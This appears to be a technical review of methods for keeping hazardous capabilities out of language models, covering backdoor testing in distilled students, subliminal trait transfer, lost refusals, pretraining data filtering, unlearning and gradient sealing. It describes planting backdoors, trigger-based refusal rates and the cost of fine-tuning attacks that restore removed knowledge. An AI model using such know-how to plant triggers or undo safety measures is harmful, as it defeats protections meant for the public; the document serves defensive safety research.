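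A model can work out some capabilities from general skills. For example, a model that has never seen multiplication but is good at addition could calculate 3 × 4 as 4 + 4 + 4. If a model can work out a hazardous capability this way, a student that matches the data-filtered model may still be dangerous, because the data-filtered model may have the capability too. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from the weapons-knowledge benchmark for their test, which makes the result easier to interpret but leaves those skills untested. Testers should test such skills separately and report the student's absolute accuracy as well as how it compares with the data-filtered model's.

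### Backdoors with known and unknown triggers

A tester who knows the trigger should measure the attack success rate, clean accuracy, and how often the behaviour occurs without the trigger. When Mansurov and colleagues trained their larger Qwen student on logits and ordinary instructions, it refused 69% of prompts with the common-word trigger and 5% of the same prompts without it, so the trigger raised the refusal rate by 64 points. The tester should look for the behaviour in any wording, not only the teacher's. Fine-tuning the student on a few triggered examples can then show whether the backdoor returns faster than in a student of a clean teacher.

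An unknown trigger allows much weaker conclusions. If none of 3,000 ordinary prompts brings out a behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than about one in a thousand such prompts, because

$$(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.05.$$

This provides almost no evidence about a secret string. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, so trying a million of them would cover 0.0005%.

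The tester can still measure how well the distillation procedure removes backdoors in general. They can plant several known backdoors in copies of the teacher, distill each copy with the same data and settings, and see which backdoors reach the students. The triggers should be as varied as possible and include common words or visual patterns as well as rare strings. In Mansurov's experiments, the same Qwen student's refusal rate ranged from 10.5% to 69% depending on the trigger, so success against one trigger is poor evidence about another. If a planted backdoor passes to its student, the procedure is unsafe. If none does, that is evidence only about triggers like the planted ones, and an attacker may have used a different kind.

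### Traits that the data doesn't show

To test for subliminal learning, the tester needs a control student. It starts from the same weights as the real student and trains on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with answers from a clean teacher. If the tester compares the real student only with the original model, they can't separate the effects of the teacher's trait from the general effects of fine-tuning.

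Mansurov and colleagues included this control in their benchmark experiments with the smallest Qwen model. These are the scores of the students that trained on number sequences as text:

| Student | GPQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 26.3% | 50.0% |
| Clean teacher's numbers | 28.3% | 47.4% |
| Benchmark teacher's numbers | 29.8% | 56.3% |

Comparing the benchmark teacher's student with the original model overstates the effect of benchmark training on GPQA. That student gained 3.5 points, but the clean teacher's student gained 2.0 without any benchmark training. On ARC, the same comparison understates the effect, giving 6.3 points instead of 8.9.

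One control student is rarely enough, because students trained the same way can differ a lot. Several controls with different random seeds show how much variation to expect. The tester should also try several system prompts and look for both the teacher's traits and related ones.

A developer who distrusts the teacher's goals may have no clean version of the teacher to use as a control. The closest substitute is probably a copy saved before the training that caused the suspicion. It is a less precise control because that training also changed the teacher's skills and style. Even with a perfect control, the developer can only measure traits that someone has thought of.

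### Wanted behaviours that disappear

Leaving something out of the transfer data can also remove behaviour that the developer wants to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests. If the data contains no such requests, a student trained from randomly initialised weights has little chance to learn to refuse them, and one that starts as a finished chat model may stop refusing them.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) measured this with 50 harmful medical prompts. The teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model, and the student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA on the teacher's answers, without separate safety training. An automatic safety classifier rated the student's answers unsafe on 43 prompts, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the original Llama model. The student can't simply have copied the teacher's rate of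 unsafe answers, since its own rate was higher.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling on harmless instructions made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models became less safe even without a separate teacher, when they trained repeatedly on harmless data they had generated themselves. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which would make refusals easy to lose.

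A developer should list the behaviours worth keeping and measure each one before and after distillation. To teach the student to refuse harmful requests, the developer can include examples of suitable refusals in the transfer data or train the student to refuse after distillation. If the refusal training comes afterwards, it is better to test for hazardous knowledge before it begins, because a student that refuses the test questions may still know the answers.

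## Choosing between distillation and methods applied during pretraining

A developer who hasn't yet pretrained a model can try to keep it from learning a hazardous subject. Researchers have tested some methods for this on much larger models than those used to test Unlearn-and-Distill, which applies unlearning to a model and then distills it into a newly initialized one. But these methods have to be in place before pretraining starts, so they can't repair a model that already exists.

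### Four ways to keep a model from learning a subject

The simplest method is to delete documents about the hazardous subject from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. A keyword search lets about 92% of documents through, and a small classifier selects which of the rest to delete. Their strictest version skips the classifier and deletes everything the keywords catch. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and the classifier used less than 1% as much compute as the training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after pretraining could resist. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the protections added after pretraining but had no effect on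 the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document, even if only two sentences in it are hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens instead. A classifier marks the tokens related to the hazardous subject, and the model isn't trained to predict them. The stronger version also replaces them with a placeholder so that the model doesn't see them. The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and medicine stood in for a hazardous subject. With the stronger version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the medical ability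 by fine-tuning after the stronger token filtering as after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity.

Both kinds of filter depend on good labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents only at a setting where more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, keeps the hazardous text in the training data, but text labelled as hazardous can change only a few removable weights. The model processes text labelled as safe with these weights switched off, so it learns to do without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

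Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after strict document filtering. After RMU, it took 50 steps. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as much as the original training data contained, so an attacker had to repeat much of the original teaching. The method made training about 5% less efficient.

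Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a related method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that adds a separate removable module for each subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. One training run can then produce both a model that knows virology for a trusted laboratory and one that doesn't for everyone else. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data.

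The most aggressive method, *DETER*, filters the documents and also trains the model to be bad at the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes the correct tokens less likely in some of the deleted documents. The researchers again used medicine, in models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They counted how many tokens of medical research papers an attacker needed to bring each model to the level of an unfiltered one:

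| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| *DETER* | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, which is 20 times as much text as after document filtering alone but only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. By the end of a longer attack, the method's advantage over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared.

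An attacker needed about 0.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to overcome document filtering in this study, but 85 million or more in the other two. One likely reason is that the target here was the score of an unfiltered model that had never been fine-tuned on research papers, so the attacker could reach it partly by teaching the filtered model how such papers are written. Shilov's models had already trained on Wikipedia, so the attacker gained little from teaching them its style. Comparisons within each study are therefore more informative than comparisons between them.

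### The effect of scale

Filtering seems to work better in larger models, at least compared with unlearning afterwards. Rathi and Radford found that larger models of every kind needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining compute, to recover the removed capabilities. This share fell faster after RMU, an unlearning method, than after filtering, so filtering's advantage grew with model size. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models also fall further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects, while the difference on other subjects stays small.

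The trend also appears outside language. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering worsened predictions about viruses more in larger models, and repairing the damage took more compute. That compute also tended to grow as a share of pretraining compute, unlike in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

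The absolute cost was still low. Fine-tuning the largest protein model back to full performance took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost at most about $80. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

Getting that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that their benchmark for hazardous biology, including its training texts, cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection could be harder to assemble. Viral protein sequences, however, are available in public databases. A developer should therefore consider both how easily an attacker could find the missing material and how many training steps the model resists.

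### Hazardous information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a research paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. This matters if a model can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could also find the information.

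Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining, did prevent the models from using the abstracts. It trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the same internal activity. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

A distilled student would probably have the same weakness, since it also lacks the facts but can still use text that supplies them. A student of a maximum-entropy teacher might be worse at using such text, because it has learned to make nearly uniform predictions on it. This seems to be untested.

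### Is distilling an unlearned model just another way to filter data?

In the online discussion of Lee and colleagues' work, Fabien Roger argued that Unlearn-and-Distill may be a form of data filtering. In Roger's view, a model unlearned with RMU contains a hidden classifier, so it produces noise when a text looks harmful and its usual predictions otherwise. A student that imitates this model learns nothing useful from the harmful text, much as if a filter had deleted that text. A developer could get the same result by labelling a small sample, training an ordinary classifier on it, and replacing the teacher's predictions with noise wherever the classifier flags harmful text.

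The method's developers replied that a teacher's predictions on harmless text can reveal a secret, as in the earlier example of the company's storage town. In a preliminary experiment with simple stories, they had seen a student learn the unwanted capability even though they had deleted the relevant text from its transfer data. Deleting text worked better when the capability was Korean, which appears in very different contexts from English. Roger doubted that RMU would prevent this kind of leak, because it should hardly change the teacher's predictions on harmless text, but neither side had tested this.

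They also argued that unlearning needs far fewer labels, covering under 0.01% of the data. This advantage mostly disappears if a classifier does the labelling. Rathi and Radford trained theirs on 8.2 million labelled tokens, about 0.02% of the roughly 36 billion that their largest model would have needed by the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Running the classifier over the rest takes compute, but no further labelling by people or large models.

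The developers' main answer was that filtering and unlearning require different knowledge. Filtering requires predicting which data will create a capability, and harmful capabilities can come from unexpected combinations of harmless facts. Someone using unlearning only has to recognise the harmful behaviour once the model shows it. They can then adjust the unlearning until the behaviour stops, and distill the result.

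Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text about medicine, which is only a proxy for text that improves medical ability, so some text that improves this ability could get past it. A developer who filters also can't tell whether the filter worked until pretraining ends, whereas one who unlearns can test the teacher before training the student.

But harmless behaviour from the teacher doesn't show that the unlearning has gone far enough. As Roger pointed out, the developer also has to check the teacher's predictions on the relevant pretraining text, which is probably about as difficult as checking a classifier.

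In one of their own experiments, the developers unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled the model into a student, but the student was still vulnerable to relearning. They say that filtering the data would have prevented this. Trees can come up in almost any story, so it may have been hard to remove them from all of the teacher's predictions. If so, unlearning, like filtering, works poorly when the unwanted capability is mixed in with everything else.

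*Deep Ignorance* also shows that filtering by topic can work well even if no one traces exactly which documents create a capability. That may be because hazardous biology consists largely of precise facts found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well for tendencies like toxicity, which don't depend on facts of this kind. The argument for targeting behaviour is strongest for tendencies, but there is little evidence so far that distillation removes them.

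The clearest advantage of unlearning is that it can begin after somebody discovers a problem. For image generators, *Pristine Models* (2026) similarly recommends handling known restrictions during pretraining and using unlearning for restrictions that arise later.

In the same discussion, before *DETER*, Roger suggested that using unlearning methods during pretraining might be powerful, and one of the developers recalled hearing that this harmed general ability. *DETER* supports Roger's guess in models of up to a billion parameters, but only if unlearning and ordinary training keep separate running averages of their past gradients. In a small model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.6 when they shared these averages and by 0.57 when they didn't.

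### Comparing the options

The table compares Unlearn-and-Distill with the four pretraining methods. The extra compute is relative to one ordinary pretraining run.

| Method | Labels needed | Extra compute | Works on an existing model | Tolerance of labelling errors | Largest model tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | About 198,000 documents to train a classifier | Under 1% | No | Low | 6.9 billion |
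| Token filtering | 8.2 million tokens to train a classifier | One classifier pass over all the data | No | Low, unless the filter deletes more than it needs to | 1.8 billion |
| Removable weights | Reliable labels for part of the data | About 5% | No | High | 5 billion with modules, 254 million with gradient masking |
| Suppression throughout pretraining | A classifier score for every document | About 2% more steps, plus filtering | No | Not tested | 1.03 billion |
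| Unlearn-and-Distill | Under 0.01% of the data | About a full second training run | Yes, by replacing it | Not tested | 300 million, or 2 billion with a partial reset |

Removable weights work well despite labelling errors because unlabelled hazardous text still mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues trained a bilingual model with a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, left unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have kept what it learned from all of it.

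Labelling errors could do more harm in *DETER*. If its classifier mislabels a useful biology article as medical, the model doesn't learn from the article and may also train against it.

The table doesn't show which method resists relearning best, because nobody has tested them all in the same way. No published experiment appears to compare Unlearn-and-Distill with any of the pretraining methods in a model with more than two billion parameters. Lee and colleagues' largest test used only a partial reset and had no data-filtered model for comparison. *DETER* didn't test Unlearn-and-Distill.

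No developer appears to have reported unlearning a model before distilling it, either. Some might do it without saying so, since companies publish little about these choices. Several mention filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details.

### A laboratory that already distills a small model

Suppose a laboratory has a teacher with 24 billion parameters and plans to distill it into a student with 8 billion, using a trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about two. The planned distillation therefore costs

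$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times10^{12}+2\times(24\times10^{9})\times10^{12}\approx 9.6\times10^{22}$$

operations. Unlearning the teacher first, even on 100 million tokens, would add

$$6\times(24\times10^{9})\times10^{8}\approx 1.4\times10^{19},$$

or about 0.015%. At that price, the laboratory has little reason not to try it. The original teacher can stay in-house for trusted users.

Most of the extra compute may come from starting the student with random weights. If the laboratory had planned to create the student by pruning the teacher, as Mistral did, switching to random weights could take several times as many training tokens.

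The laboratory should probably filter the transfer data as well. The filter would remove hazardous text that the teacher still predicts well, and the unlearning would reduce leaks through harmless text. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, so the laboratory should first try it on a small student and compare how quickly that student and a data-filtered model relearn the subject.

If the laboratory is also about to pretrain its next teacher, it would do better to filter that teacher's data. Lee's matching experiment suggests that students of a filtered teacher will be about as slow to learn the subject as the teacher.

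### A laboratory that must fix a released model

A laboratory can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and releasing a better version protects only against those who don't keep the old one. If the weights are still private, the laboratory can immediately train the model to unlearn the hazardous subject and screen prompts and answers while it prepares a replacement.

For a replacement of the same size, filtering the original data and pretraining again is probably better. Distillation takes about a third more compute for the same number of tokens, and the evidence for filtering comes from a model more than 20 times as large. Distillation makes more sense if a smaller replacement would do, if it needs far fewer tokens than pretraining, or if the laboratory no longer has the original data.

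A laboratory that can afford neither distillation nor methods applied during pretraining has to change the existing weights. It could try a partial reset, but in the one realistic test, this lowered the model's general knowledge score by about five points.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer option, gradient sealing. Many units in a language model output almost nothing when their input is strongly negative, and small changes to that input barely change the output. The method briefly trains a throwaway copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find the units that would help the model learn it. It then trains the original model so that these units receive strongly negative inputs on text about that subject. Later fine-tuning on the subject produces only a weak gradient through these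 units, which slows relearning.

Li and colleagues report that this resists fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning in several model families. They also show why ordinary unlearning isn't enough, using a model that had never learned about certain fictional authors. After RMU, it scored 0.032 on a test of how much it could reproduce about them. Fine-tuning on other facts about the same authors raised the score to 0.257.

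Gradient sealing leaves most of the old network in place, so the laboratory should assume that it suppresses the capability rather than removing it until stronger attacks have failed to recover it. If the weights will be public and the subject is dangerous enough, it would be safer to delay the release until the laboratory can afford to train a replacement.
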